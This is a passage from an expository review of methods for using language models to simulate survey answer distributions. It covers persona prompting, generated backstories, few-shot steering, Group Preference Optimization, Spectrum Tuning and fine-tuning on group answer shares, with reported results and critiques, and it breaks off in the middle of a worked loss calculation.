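A model may favour the first answer on the list, or the letter A, regardless of the answer's content. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) separated these two biases by shuffling both the order of the answers and the letters attached to them, then recording how often the model chose each position and each letter. A model with neither bias would choose every position and every letter equally often, because shuffling gives each answer the same chance of appearing in any position and with any letter.

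Averaging over many shuffled versions cancels the bias, but equal shares after shuffling may mean that the model has no information about the question. A model that always picks the first answer looks unanimous when the order is fixed. After shuffling, it appears to divide its support equally among all the answers, even though its choice does not depend on their content. Jang and colleagues report that reordering pushed the answers in the 2023 study towards equal shares.

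Varying the prompt can still recover some information. When Jang and colleagues varied the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the description of the simulated person, GPT-4o's error on OpinionQA fell from 0.46 to 0.36. The differences between its simulated Democrats and Republicans also correlated more strongly with those in Pew's data (0.68, up from 0.57), which random noise would not have caused. The error was still well above the 0.22 that the same model reached by describing the distribution in one call.

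Ahnert and colleagues tested the stability of each readout method by reversing the options and by replacing full answers with letters. They measured agreement between the versions on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. For models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, first-token probabilities scored 0.27, stated percentages 0.60, and a single choice from a fixed list 0.74. First-token probabilities are thus less stable as well as less accurate, and they advise against using them for simulated surveys.

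### Emulation against estimation

Researchers disagree about whether language models can simulate public opinion. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of the disagreement comes from treating emulation and estimation as one task. It compares three base models with their post-trained versions on both tasks, using 59 four-option questions about the economy that Pew asked in September 2019. The comparison covers the general public and six groups: Democrats, Republicans, very liberal people, very conservative people, people with high incomes, and Protestants.

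For emulation, each model answered every question 100 times in its own words, and a judge model sorted the replies. A base model can't follow instructions reliably, so the researchers had it continue an interview transcript. To get a Democrat's answers, they wrote an earlier exchange in which the participant says "I am a Democrat". The post-trained models received an instruction to answer as a person with that trait. For estimation, both kinds of model stated percentages. The average total variation was:

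| Model | Emulation, base | Emulation, post-trained | Estimation, base | Estimation, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

The base models were better emulators in every pair and condition. The post-trained models were better estimators in two of the three pairs, and the smallest pair was almost tied. Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers tested only on estimation, did best of all with 0.142.

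The base models' success at emulation is relative, since they beat a uniform guess, which scored 0.271, in only 11 of 21 comparisons. They look better on Wasserstein distance, beating the uniform guess in 20 of 21 comparisons, because their misplaced answers tended to be near the right ones on the scale. Someone who only wants to know a group's answer shares would do better to ask a large post-trained model for percentages.

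Emulation also has to preserve the differences between groups. Grief-Albert and colleagues measured the total variation distance between each pair of the six named groups, first in the survey and then in the simulated answers. The base models shrank these distances to about 70 percent of their real size, while the post-trained models roughly doubled them. If two groups really differed by 0.20, a typical base model would put them about 0.14 apart and a typical post-trained model about 0.40 apart. The base models also ranked the pairs by distance more accurately. The doubling fits other evidence that post-trained models stereotype group members.

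Grief-Albert and colleagues offer two explanations. The first, which draws on earlier work by Anthropic researchers, is that post-training narrows the many voices a base model can imitate into one helpful assistant character. When a user asks for a Republican, the model produces the assistant's impression of one, so all the simulated Republicans resemble each other. The same character would be good at estimation, since a helpful assistant answers factual questions about a group as accurately as it can.

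The simpler explanation is that post-training makes output less random, with no character involved. This could also account for the exaggerated differences. Suppose 55 percent of one group and 45 percent of another choose A over B. A model that always answers with each group's most common choice turns this 10-point difference into a 100-point one. The coin results also fit this explanation, because GPT-4o repeated itself when there was no group to imitate. But they don't rule out the first explanation, since a single assistant character might also have a favourite number. Grief-Albert and colleagues say that deciding between them would require finding the stage of training at which variety disappears, and checking whether answers for different groups pass through the same internal representations.

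Several features of the study limit how far its results extend. All the questions concern economics, a subject on which Americans divide strongly by party. The survey dates from 2019, but the models learned from text written as late as 2024 or 2025, so some of the apparent error may be real change in opinion. The judge agreed with a human annotator from the research team on 74 percent of 200 replies, and it could sort only about 80 to 87 percent of the base models' replies. A separate test with first-token probabilities gave results in the same direction, so the judge is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Outsiders can't check whether the pattern holds for the largest models, because their base versions aren't public.

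The pattern also varies among post-trained models. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), most general-purpose models were more accurate when they stated a distribution than when researchers sampled their answers, but models trained on human behaviour tended to show the reverse. One of them, Centaur-70B, ranked second at simulating people's answers and last at stating distributions. *Sample What You Say* (2026) trained a model to draw answers in the proportions given in its prompt, which cut the model's error on GlobalOpinionQA distributions by at least 86 percent.

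## Naming the group in the prompt

Persona prompting steers a model without survey answers or training. The researcher names or describes the group, adds the survey question with its possible answers, and obtains the answer shares with one of the readout methods. The description changes the shares because a language model's probabilities depend on all the preceding text. In an example from *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), "home" is likely after "Can you come" and "bananas" is not, while the reverse is true after "Can you eat". In the same way, "I am a Democrat" should raise the probability of answers that Democrats tend to give.

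Three formats are common, according to Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024), in *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*. For Democrats, they might look like this:

| Format | Text placed before the survey question |
|---|---|
| Question and answer | An earlier question, "In politics today, do you consider yourself a Republican, a Democrat or an independent?", with the answer "Democrat" |
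| First-person biography | "In politics today, I consider myself a Democrat." |
| Instruction to portray | "Answer the next question as if you considered yourself a Democrat." |

The first two formats suit a base model, which can continue them like any other document. The third requires a model that follows instructions. All three describe one person, but a prompt can also refer to the whole group. For example, Meister and colleagues asked models to simulate an answer from "a group of Democrats".

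### Profiles copied from real respondents

A party label alone leaves out the differences among Democrats. Argyle and colleagues therefore wrote a first-person profile for each participant in a real survey. One profile describes a liberal, strongly Democratic white woman who is poor and old. They called the set of simulated people a silicon sample. The population's answer shares are again a weighted average, now taken over profiles instead of groups.

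Without a profile of a respondent in the prompt, a model's answers reflect whatever mix of people wrote its training text. Copying profiles from a representative survey replaces that mix with the group's actual mix. This doesn't help if the model is wrong about how people with a given profile answer.

Argyle and colleagues tested this on GPT-3, a base model from 2020, using profiles with up to ten traits. GPT-3 completed sentences such as "In 2016, I voted for". The Republican candidate's share in 2012 was 39.1 percent in the simulated sample and 40.4 percent among the real participants. The corresponding figures were 43.2 and 47.7 percent in 2016, and 47.2 and 41.2 percent in 2020. GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so it could not have included the 2020 result.

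GPT-3 matched some groups much better than others. It predicted the votes of 97 percent of strong partisans in all three elections. For independents who leaned towards neither party, it was right 59, 62 and 53 percent of the time, hardly better than chance. The profiles included party and ideology, which nearly determine a partisan's vote, so this was an easy test for most groups. For most survey questions, no trait in the profile is so closely tied to the answer.

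In another test, GPT-3 listed four words to describe each party's supporters. Judges thought people had written 61.2 percent of GPT-3's lists and 61.7 percent of the lists people had actually written. They correctly guessed the writer's party for 60.1 percent of the human lists but 52.8 percent of GPT-3's. A third test gave GPT-3 a person's answers to eleven survey questions and asked for the twelfth. The links between answers were about as strong in the simulated data as in the real data, with an average difference of 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1.

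That third result depends heavily on the set-up. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, repeated the study with 66 other reasonable configurations, and the correlation between the simulated and human patterns ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. Cummins also tried 252 configurations on two psychological scales that 85 people had completed, varying the model, its sampling settings, the traits in the profile, and whether the items were presented together or separately. Configurations that did well on one measure, such as ranking the participants correctly, often did badly on another, such as matching the spread of scores. A researcher who tries several prompts and reports only the best match can therefore make persona prompting look much better than it is.

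### Generated life stories

In a method called Anthology, Moon and colleagues replaced the list of traits with a life story, which reads more like something a person would write. They gave a base model the prompt "Tell me about yourself" and collected about 10,000 replies. In one, the narrator is in their 60s, grew up poor in the backwoods, and remembers a mother who spent grocery money on roses. Such a story suggests values and a way of speaking as well as an age and an income.

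The stories don't always mention the traits that a survey records, so the researchers asked each narrator the survey's demographic questions several times. They then scored how well each narrator fit a real respondent by multiplying the probabilities of the respondent's traits. If a narrator answers as a woman 80 percent of the time, as someone over 65 half the time and as a Democrat 60 percent of the time, the score for an older Democratic woman is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24. The researchers matched each respondent to a high-scoring story, added the respondent's traits to it, and asked the survey questions.

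Anthology was tested on only six to eight questions from each of three Pew surveys. Compared with earlier prompt formats, it reduced the Wasserstein distance to the human answers by up to 18 percent and improved measures of consistency by up to 27 percent. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) extends the method to longer stories told over a whole interview and uses a second model to check the replies.

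Moon and colleagues consider post-trained models "completely unsuitable" for this because the life stories they write are short, evasive and vague, and the people they simulate are always positive and helpful. That rules out the largest chatbots, whose base versions aren't public.

### Demographic Pluralism

*Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a different method to restore variety, one that works with post-trained models. The method estimates a country's answer shares from public population statistics, without survey answers. One of the paper's examples is a question put to Belgians about whether Germany has too much influence in the European Union.

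First, a model chooses which traits matter for the question. Age and gender are always included, and for this question the model added education and religion but not ethnicity. The method then forms every combination of these traits, called a cell, and multiplies the population shares to estimate the cell's size:

w = P(age and gender) × P(education) × P(religion)

This assumes the traits are independent, which they aren't, since older people are often more religious. A model therefore removes combinations it classifies as implausible, and the remaining weights are rescaled to add up to one. This leaves 29 cells for Belgium. The largest, Christian men aged 15 to 64 with a university-level education, has a weight of 11.7 percent.

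Next, a model invents a typical person for each cell and writes one to three opinions that such a person might hold. In the largest Belgian cell this is Pieter, who in one version thinks Germany dominates decisions and in another thinks its influence is about right. Each version goes into a separate prompt with the survey question, and the first-token probabilities supply its answer shares. The method averages these within each cell and then combines the cells:

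P(y) = Σ_i w_i × (1/m_i) Σ_j P_ij(y)

Here m_i is the number of opinions in cell i, and P_ij(y) is the probability of answer y for opinion j in that cell. A typical question needed 44 of these prompts per country, and a few needed over a thousand.

Wu and colleagues tested four small open models on GlobalOpinionQA. The table gives the Jensen-Shannon distance, where lower is better, on the 57 percent of questions they kept for testing. Modular Pluralism averages the answers of several models, each trained on text from a different community. The fine-tuning method, by Cao and colleagues (2025), trains the model directly on survey answers to other questions.

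| Method | Mistral 7B | Phi 3.5 | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the country only | 0.327 | 0.417 | 0.394 | 0.406 |
| Modular Pluralism | 0.305 | 0.316 | 0.308 | 0.315 |
| Fine-tuning on survey answers | 0.217 | 0.362 | 0.539 | 0.314 |
| Demographic Pluralism | 0.292 | 0.272 | 0.270 | 0.281 |

Demographic Pluralism beat fine-tuning on three of the four models, but this is weak evidence that prompting is better than training. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5 did worse than the same model with only a country name in its prompt, so the training must have gone wrong. Training worked well on Mistral, where it produced the best score in the table by a wide margin. Wu and colleagues also ran each method only once in this comparison.

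The demographic cells contributed less than the method's name suggests. On the full benchmark, where lower scores are better, Qwen3 scored 0.408 when the prompt named only the country. It scored 0.396 with demographic cells but a single opinion in each, 0.315 with several opinions and no cells, and 0.276 with both. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking for different opinions, not from specifying who held them. Some of it may have come simply from averaging many overconfident answers, which spreads the shares out. A uniform-guess baseline would help show how much, but the main comparisons don't include one.

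Giving every cell the same weight worked slightly better than using the population weights, by 0.002 to 0.008 on the full benchmark, even though it overcounts small cells. In the Belgian example, the smallest cell would count for about 220 times its estimated share of the population. Wu and colleagues found that larger cells tended to have larger errors, so equal weighting reduces the influence of the worst estimates. They don't know why, and they don't recommend equal weights as a general rule.

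For a named group, the accuracy of individual cells matters more than that of the national total. Wu and colleagues compared cells with matching respondents in the original surveys and found an average distance of 0.267 for Qwen2.5, down from 0.381 when each cell had only one opinion. Many of these survey targets must be very noisy. In the Belgian example, young and middle-aged Muslim men with little schooling have a weight of 0.4 percent, which would be about four people in a survey of 1,000.

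### Learning the weights from survey answers

Wang, Khoo and Wang (2025), in *Prompts to Proxies*, drop the requirement that simulated people resemble the population at all. They create up to 300 simulated respondents from traits such as ideology, values and habits of thought, favouring traits that produce varied answers. Every simulated respondent answers the survey. A regression then finds the weights that best reproduce the real answer shares:

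minimise Σ (r_ik − Σ_j w_j d_jik)² + α Σ |w_j|

Here r_ik is the share of real people who chose answer k to question i, and d_jik is 1 if simulated respondent j chose that answer and 0 otherwise. The last term penalises large weights, which removes most of the simulated respondents and leaves a small panel. The researchers fit the weights on 85 percent of a survey's questions and use them to predict the rest.

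Across 14 Pew surveys, the average squared error on the unseen questions was 0.014, or typically about 12 percentage points per answer. Profiles based on US census data, weighted by the same regression, had an error of 0.029. Profiles that a model had invented freely did slightly better, at 0.025. On a survey about science, averaging the simulated respondents instead of learning their weights raised the error from 0.009 to 0.033.

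A test on Hong Kong gives further evidence that profiles needn't resemble the people they stand for. Simulated Americans, reweighted to fit Hong Kong's answers to some questions, predicted its answers to others better on average than simulated Hong Kong respondents did. But the Hong Kong profiles were more often the better predictors on the questions where Hong Kong and the United States differed most, which are the questions where knowledge of the group matters.

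The method needs real answers from the target group, and Wang and colleagues claim only that it predicts answers to other questions in the same survey. Wu and colleagues tested the method on GlobalOpinionQA, which mixes surveys, and it scored between 0.290 and 0.360 on questions from 19 countries. Demographic Pluralism scored between 0.265 and 0.291 on the same questions without using any survey answers. The comparison used smaller models than the Gemini model in the original study, and the method wasn't designed for this task.

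### Stereotypes and missing disagreement

Naming a group can push a model towards a caricature of its members. In the book survey by Meister and colleagues, Democrats chose "very unlikely to read" for 33 percent of their ratings, but five models answering as Democrats chose it for an average of only 13 percent. The models chose "very likely to read" 25 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for the real Democrats. They apparently turned an association between Democrats and reading into enthusiasm for almost any book. The human figures come from a few hundred crowd workers, who may not represent Democrats in general, but a 20-point gap is too large to dismiss for that reason alone.

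A model can also get a group's typical answer right while leaving out the disagreement within the group. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, cite Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) for the finding that language models misrepresent and flatten identity groups. To measure the flattening, they used Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini to simulate 14,000 people, each with the traits of one respondent to the European Social Survey, and compared the simulated answers to 15 questions with the respondents' own.

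If the total variation in the real answers is scaled to 100 units, differences between profiles accounted for about 19 units and differences among people with the same profile for about 81. Among the simulated people, differences between profiles accounted for 62 units with Gemini and 47 with GPT-5-mini. The published figures imply that simulated people with the same profile varied far too little, by only about 27 units with Gemini and 17 with GPT-5-mini. Gemini's total variation was close to the human total, so a check on the whole population could have missed the problem.

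The models seemed to rely on a few traits at a time, especially those closest in meaning to the question. When Suchecki and Florès removed the most influential trait from the profile, the second most influential took its place for 13 of the 15 questions. Running the same profile again produced variation equal to only 12 percent of what the real profiles leave unexplained. Simulating more people with the same description would therefore mostly produce the same answers.

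Naming the group doesn't reliably move answers in the right direction either. Suchecki and Florès report an earlier analysis of the same survey, in which C. Wang (2026) found that adding the country's name raised the median correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52. But the results varied widely between questions, so a researcher can't know in advance whether the label will help with a new one.

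### Label, post-training or readout

These failures don't all have the same cause. The mistake about Democrats and books comes mainly from how little information the label gave the models. The gap shrank considerably when the same models also received examples of Democrats' real ratings, so they could still give a better answer after post-training. A different readout wouldn't necessarily have helped, because a model can also state a stereotype as a percentage.

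A longer description doesn't fully solve the problem. The profiles in the European study included personal values as well as demographic traits, but the models still gave people with the same profile answers that were too similar. Profiles leave most of the variation in real people's answers unexplained, and a good simulation would need to reproduce that variation.

Post-training is probably part of the reason models exaggerate the differences between groups. In the comparison by Grief-Albert and colleagues, only the post-trained models did so. Suchecki and Florès tested only post-trained models and don't claim that post-training caused their result. Moon and colleagues are more confident that it plays a role, but they base their view largely on experience with models with and without post-training.

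How the model is asked to report opinions also contributes to the lack of disagreement. GPT-4o's error roughly doubled when Jang and colleagues had it simulate people instead of stating percentages, so a researcher who doesn't need simulated individuals can avoid much of the problem by asking for percentages.

Defenders of simulated samples can reply that some of these tests are too strict. Argyle and colleagues never expected a simulated person to give the same answers as the real person behind the profile, and matching the share of a group that gives each answer doesn't require it. In the European study, the simulated answers correlated at only 0.28 and 0.26 with the matched individuals' answers, but they were closer to the average answer for each profile than the real respondents' answers were. Suchecki and Florès accept simulated respondents for testing questionnaires, exploring ideas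 and comparing broad segments of the population.

This reply works for averages but not for opinion distributions, because when a group's simulated members agree too much, the share giving each answer is wrong even if the average is right. The problem remains with newer models. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared a quick and a slow way of simulating a national sample with GPT-5.4. The quick method was at least as accurate and much cheaper, but the answers from both differed meaningfully from those of real people.

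## Giving the model examples of the group's answers

A researcher who wants to predict how a group will answer a new question often knows how it answered older ones. Few-shot steering puts some of those results in the prompt as worked examples (called "shots" in machine learning), usually next to the group's name. Like persona prompting, it leaves the model's weights unchanged, but it gives the model some measurements of the group as well as a label.

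### Finding and using the examples

The method needs a collection of survey questions with known answer shares for the group. For each new question, it takes four steps:

1. Compute an embedding of the new question and of every question in the collection. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model produces from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. Compare the new question's embedding with all the others and keep the five most similar questions.
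3. Write a prompt with the group's name, the five questions, the group's shares for each, and then the new question.
4. Ask the model for the group's shares on the new question.

The usual measure of similarity in step 2 is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings u and v:

sim(u, v) = Σ u_i v_i / (√Σ u_i² × √Σ v_i²)

This example uses embeddings of two numbers, though real ones have hundreds or thousands. Suppose a new question about driverless cars and accidents has the embedding (0.8, 0.6). A stored question about driverless cars and traffic jams has (0.6, 0.8), and one about church attendance has (0.6, −0.8). The new question's similarity is 0.96 to the traffic question and 0 to the church question, so the method picks the traffic question.

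Meister and colleagues give an example of the finished prompt for Americans aged 18 to 29. The new question is whether widespread driverless vehicles would raise, lower or not change the number of people killed or injured in traffic. In the prompt, 69 percent of the group had heard a lot about driverless vehicles, 65 percent expected much less traffic in major cities, and 78 percent expected many drivers to lose their jobs. The sample estimate is that 60 percent expect fewer casualties, 30 percent expect more and 10 percent expect no change.

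Someone who knows only that the group is young has to guess whether young people trust the technology. The 65 percent figure is direct evidence that most of them expect at least one benefit but that they are far from unanimous. Persona prompts tend to leave out that disagreement. Recent examples can also show how opinion has changed since the model was trained, such as the reversal between Republicans and Democrats on American science.

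Five sets of survey results give a model information about the group, but also show it how widely people's answers usually spread. Giving the model another group's results would show how much of the benefit is specific to the group, but Meister and colleagues didn't include this control.

Another problem is that the model can copy the answer shares of very similar example questions. OpinionQA contains many variants of the same question, so Meister and colleagues found the ten nearest questions and kept the five with the most distinct answer shares. Their description doesn't make clear whether the shares had to differ from each other or from the correct answer. If they had to differ from the correct answer, nobody could apply the filter to a new question, where the correct answer is unknown.

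### Where examples improved the match

Meister and colleagues tested each model with the group's name alone and with the name plus five examples. When the models stated percentages, the average total variation changed as follows:

| Model | OpinionQA | NYT Book Opinions | GlobalOpinionQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.238 → 0.146 | 0.285 → 0.207 | 0.275 → 0.208 |
| GPT-4 | 0.181 → 0.179 | 0.248 → 0.208 | 0.319 → 0.237 |
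| Llama 3 70B | 0.226 → 0.211 | 0.257 → 0.208 | 0.327 → 0.234 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.222 → 0.200 | 0.297 → 0.221 | 0.333 → 0.252 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.292 → 0.280 | 0.239 → 0.226 | 0.397 → 0.314 |
| Uniform guess | 0.381 | 0.223 | 0.486 |

The error fell in every case, although GPT-4's improvement on OpinionQA was too small to be meaningful. The gains were largest and most consistent on questions about countries.

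On the book data, the examples mostly offset the error that the label had added. With only a label, every model did worse than a uniform guess. Claude 3 Opus had an error of 0.210 when the prompt named no group and 0.285 with a label. Using both a label and examples brought the error to 0.207, only slightly lower than with neither.

Meister and colleagues report that when models produced sequences of 30 answers rather than stating percentages, examples worked better than labels for every model except GPT-3.5. With examples, GPT-3.5's error on these sequences rose from 0.317 to 0.339 on OpinionQA but fell from 0.432 to 0.366 on GlobalOpinionQA. The exception therefore depends on both the dataset and the output format.

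When crowd workers received the same five sets of results, their error also fell, by 0.01 to 0.04 on OpinionQA and by about 0.04 on the books.

### Where examples made it worse

Suh and colleagues found the opposite on OpinionQA. They gave four base models either a group label or a label with the five nearest questions from other Pew surveys, and measured the Wasserstein distance:

| Model | OpinionQA, label | OpinionQA, examples | SubPOP-Eval, label | SubPOP-Eval, examples |
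|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.173 | 0.186 | 0.206 | 0.217 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.170 | 0.175 | 0.196 | 0.194 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.153 | 0.174 | 0.187 | 0.175 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.138 | 0.166 | 0.160 | 0.182 |

Examples increased the error of all four models on OpinionQA. On SubPOP-Eval, which consists of questions from the General Social Survey, they reduced Mistral's error, barely changed Llama 2 13B's and increased the other two models' error. With examples, Llama 2 7B did worse than a uniform guess on both benchmarks.

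This comparison changes both the prompt and how the answers are read. Suh and colleagues took the label results from the probabilities of the answer letters. With examples, they asked the models to write percentages in JSON, a text format for structured data. The extra error could therefore come from writing percentages rather than from the examples. Meister and colleagues read the answers the same way on both sides of their comparison.

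Suh and colleagues suspect that the prompt format partly explains this result, and their results with labels show that format can matter a lot. Llama 3 70B scored 0.138 when the label was written as a question and answer, but 0.209 when it was written as an instruction to answer as a member of the group. That difference is more than twice as large as the apparent harm from examples. The table shows the best of three label formats, but the researchers report only one format for examples.

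Small models also have trouble producing percentages. In tests by Meister and colleagues for their benchmark, Llama 2 7B followed the instruction to give them only 52 percent of the time, and Llama 2 13B did so 83 percent of the time.

But the JSON requirement can't explain every failure. In *Group Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023) prompted two post-trained models, Alpaca 7B and Llama 2 13B Chat, with 15 or 20 examples of a group's answer shares and asked them to select one option. On OpinionQA, both models matched the groups less well than they did with no information about the group. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the models had seen little text in this format during training. The prompts left out the group's name, so the experiment doesn't test whether adding examples to the name helps.

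A second possible cause is that Suh and colleagues used base models. Llama 3 70B appears in both studies, and examples helped the post-trained version but hurt the base version, so size alone can't be the reason. But base models are probably not worse at learning from examples in general. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) found that post-training more often weakened than strengthened models' ability to learn from examples in the prompt. Many of the examples in that paper were individual answers, which a base model only has to continue. Lists of percentages may be harder for a base model to use.

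The choice of examples could also matter. Suh and colleagues used the five nearest questions without filtering them, and some topics had no close match. For instance, OpinionQA includes a survey about guns, but none of the surveys that supplied the examples focused on guns. But poor matches can't fully explain the harm. The examples for SubPOP-Eval came from a different pollster, yet they did less harm on average than those for OpinionQA.

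The different ways of obtaining the shares are the most likely explanation, but only a new experiment could confirm it. That experiment would give the same examples to the base and post-trained versions of one model, and obtain shares from both token probabilities and stated percentages. Where the answer options match, it should also use the average of the examples' shares as a baseline, since neither study shows that a language model does better than that. For now, the evidence supports adding examples when a capable post-trained model states percentages, but not in every prompt.

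### Group Preference Optimization

If a language model uses examples badly, one solution is to train a separate network to use them well. Group Preference Optimization (GPO) adds a small neural network, which Zhao and colleagues call a preference module, to an unchanged language model. The module learns from many groups how a few of a group's answers predict the rest, then predicts the answers of a group that was not in its training data.

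The language model only produces embeddings. For each possible answer to a survey question, it embeds the question and answer together as x. The module pairs x with y, the share of the group that chose that answer. The Pew question about American science would give three pairs for Republicans, with shares of 0.19, 0.49 and 0.32.

In each round of training, the module receives all the pairs for one randomly chosen group, but with some of the shares hidden. If the first m shares are visible and the rest are hidden, training adjusts the module to maximise:

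Σ_{i=m+1}^{n} log p(y_i | x_i, x_1, y_1, …, x_m, y_m)

Each training round rewards the module for giving a high probability to the hidden shares. The next round uses another group and another random split, so the module has to infer what the group is like from the visible answers and can't rely on memorising one group's opinions. It can then make predictions for a new group without further training, as long as it is given some of that group's answers. The module ignores the order of the examples, and a final step makes the predicted shares for each question add up to one.

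Zhao and colleagues tested GPO on 500 OpinionQA questions with 22 US groups, and on 2,554 GlobalOpinionQA questions with 14 countries. They trained the module on 40, 60 or 80 percent of the groups and tested it on the others, using Alpaca 7B and Llama 2 13B Chat for the embeddings. For each test group, the module received 15 examples with Alpaca embeddings and 20 with Llama embeddings.

GPO's alignment score, on which 1 is a perfect match, was on average 7.1 percent higher than the best alternative's on OpinionQA and 8.4 percent higher on GlobalOpinionQA. With Alpaca on OpinionQA, the score rose from 0.920 to 0.946 as the share of groups used for training increased from 40 to 80 percent. The next-best method on OpinionQA was fine-tuning a language model to use examples from many groups, which took about 4.7 times as long as training GPO. Both methods did much better than simply putting examples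 in a prompt, which suggests that the examples contained useful information that the models couldn't use without training for the task.

The size of GPO's advantage is harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues describe holding out groups but not questions, so they apparently trained the module on other groups' answers to the test questions. It could have learned roughly how Americans answer each question and adjusted that estimate for the new group. The US groups also overlap, so if Republicans are the test group, many of them already appear in the training data as men, women or Southerners.

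Zhao and colleagues don't report the average of the training groups' answers to the same question, which would be a fair baseline. GPO also did well on countries, whose populations don't overlap, so shared respondents can't account for all of its success. These results are evidence of how GPO performs on new groups, but they don't show how it would perform on questions that nobody has asked before.

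GPO doesn't need the group's name, and adding it reduced the score by 0.01 to 0.02 on OpinionQA. Zhao and colleagues think this is because the small module lacks a language model's general knowledge of what a label such as "Hindu" implies and can use only the pattern of answers.

The module also produces shares rather than text, so to influence what a chatbot writes, it would have to score the chatbot's draft replies or guide further training. Zhao and colleagues explain how this could work, but they tested the module only on multiple-choice questions.

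### Spectrum Tuning

Spectrum Tuning trains the language model itself to use descriptions and examples. Sorensen and colleagues collected more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources into Spectrum Suite. The tasks include predicting people's survey answers and chatbot preferences, writing poems in a given form, and continuing a series of random numbers. No task has a single correct output that the model could know in advance.

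Each training text starts with a description z of the task, followed by several inputs x and outputs y. For a survey task, these could be questions and one participant's answers. The model is penalised only for its predictions of the outputs:

loss = −Σ_j log p(y_j | z, x_1, y_1, …, x_{j−1}, y_{j−1}, x_j)

The model predicts the first answer from only the description and the question. As in a base model's training, the loss pushes its probabilities towards people's actual answer shares. For later answers, the model can also use the participant's earlier ones, so the same loss trains it to learn from examples. The training leaves out the description 20 percent of the time and shuffles the examples. It goes through the data only once, because repeated passes could lead the model to memorise particular answers.

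Sorensen and colleagues trained base versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B, and tested them on tasks from other sources. When the prompt contained examples, the trained models gave the right answer a higher probability than the base models did in 14 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons. Their single best guess was significantly more accurate in only three comparisons, and less accurate in two. Training therefore mostly improved the models' probabilities, which are what matter for matching a distribution.

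The researchers also compared the models' token probabilities with known distributions. The table gives the Jensen-Shannon divergence on GlobalOpinionQA, where lower is better:

| Model | Base | Post-trained | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |

Across seven datasets and three models, Spectrum Tuning matched the target distributions more closely than the base model in 10 cases, about equally well in 10 and worse in one. Sorensen and colleagues believe theirs is the first method to beat base models on unseen datasets of this kind. That claim is too broad, because Suh and colleagues had already fine-tuned models on survey data and reported lower errors than base models on a new pollster's questions.

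The models in these distribution tests were given a description of the group but no examples of its answers, so the tests don't measure how much a group's past answers would help. The models improved much less over base models than over ordinary chatbots, so most of their gain over chatbots comes from avoiding the damage done by standard post-training.

The researchers changed one part of the training at a time to find out what made it work. Penalising only the last output in each text raised the average divergence from 0.069 to 0.103, probably because the model no longer practised answering from a description alone. Penalising only the first output left the divergence almost unchanged, but the model produced fewer different valid outputs when it had examples to follow. Training on texts from tasks with one correct answer gave a divergence of 0.111, compared with 0.086 for the same number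 of texts from Spectrum Suite.

The method also worked on models that had already gone through standard post-training. Spectrum Tuning reduced their average divergence from 0.228 to 0.069, the same as for models trained from the base version. Post-training therefore doesn't permanently destroy a model's ability to spread its answers. However, the trained models perform about as well as base models on general tests, and worse than ordinary post-trained ones. They also often ignore precise instructions, such as a request to answer in five words.

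## Fine-tuning on the answer shares of survey groups

Spectrum Tuning often trains a model on one person's answers at a time, so the model has to infer how a group's answers are distributed. Surveys already report the share of each group that chose each answer, so Suh and colleagues trained models directly on those shares. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) did the same for countries in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*. Both found large improvements over prompting the same models, but some of the improvement depended little on which group the prompt named.

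### The training example and the loss

Each training example consists of a group, a survey question and the group's answer shares. In one example from Suh and colleagues, the group is people who live in the US South. The prompt begins with a question about which part of the country the respondent lives in, followed by the answer "South". Next comes the survey question, which is how likely it is that a woman will lose a job or promotion to an equally or less qualified man. The model assigns a probability to each answer letter, and training compares these probabilities with the share of Southerners who chose each answer.

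The comparison uses the KL divergence:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p_i ln(p_i / q_i)

Here p_i is the share of the group that chose answer i, and q_i is the model's probability for it. The result is 0 for a perfect match. Training adjusts the model to make the average result over all groups and questions as small as possible.

The KL divergence depends on the order of p and q. With the survey shares first, as above, it is called the forward KL divergence, and it heavily penalises a model for missing an answer that people give. For the group that splits 40/30/20/10, the prediction 45/33/22/0 has an infinite forward KL divergence because it assigns no probability to an answer that 10 percent of the group chose. With the order reversed, the divergence is only about 0.11, so a model could leave out this minority with only a small penalty. Suh and colleagues chose the forward version because it encourages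 the model to cover all the common answers.

*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* trains on OpinionQA with cross-entropy, −Σ p_i ln q_i. This leads to the same updates because the two losses differ only by a term that depends on the survey shares, which are fixed during training.

### One update, worked through

Suppose the group splits 40/30/20/10 over answers A to D, and the model predicts 85/10/4/1. The loss is:

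0.40 ln(0.40/0.85) + 0.30 ln(0.30/0.10) + 0.20 ln(0.20/0.04) + 0.10 ln(0.10/0.01) ≈ 0.58

The model computes a score z_i for each answer and turns the scores into probabilities with q_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j). To reduce the loss, the training procedure needs its gradient, which is how fast the loss rises as each score rises. For this loss, the gradient is simply the prediction minus the target, q_i − p_i:

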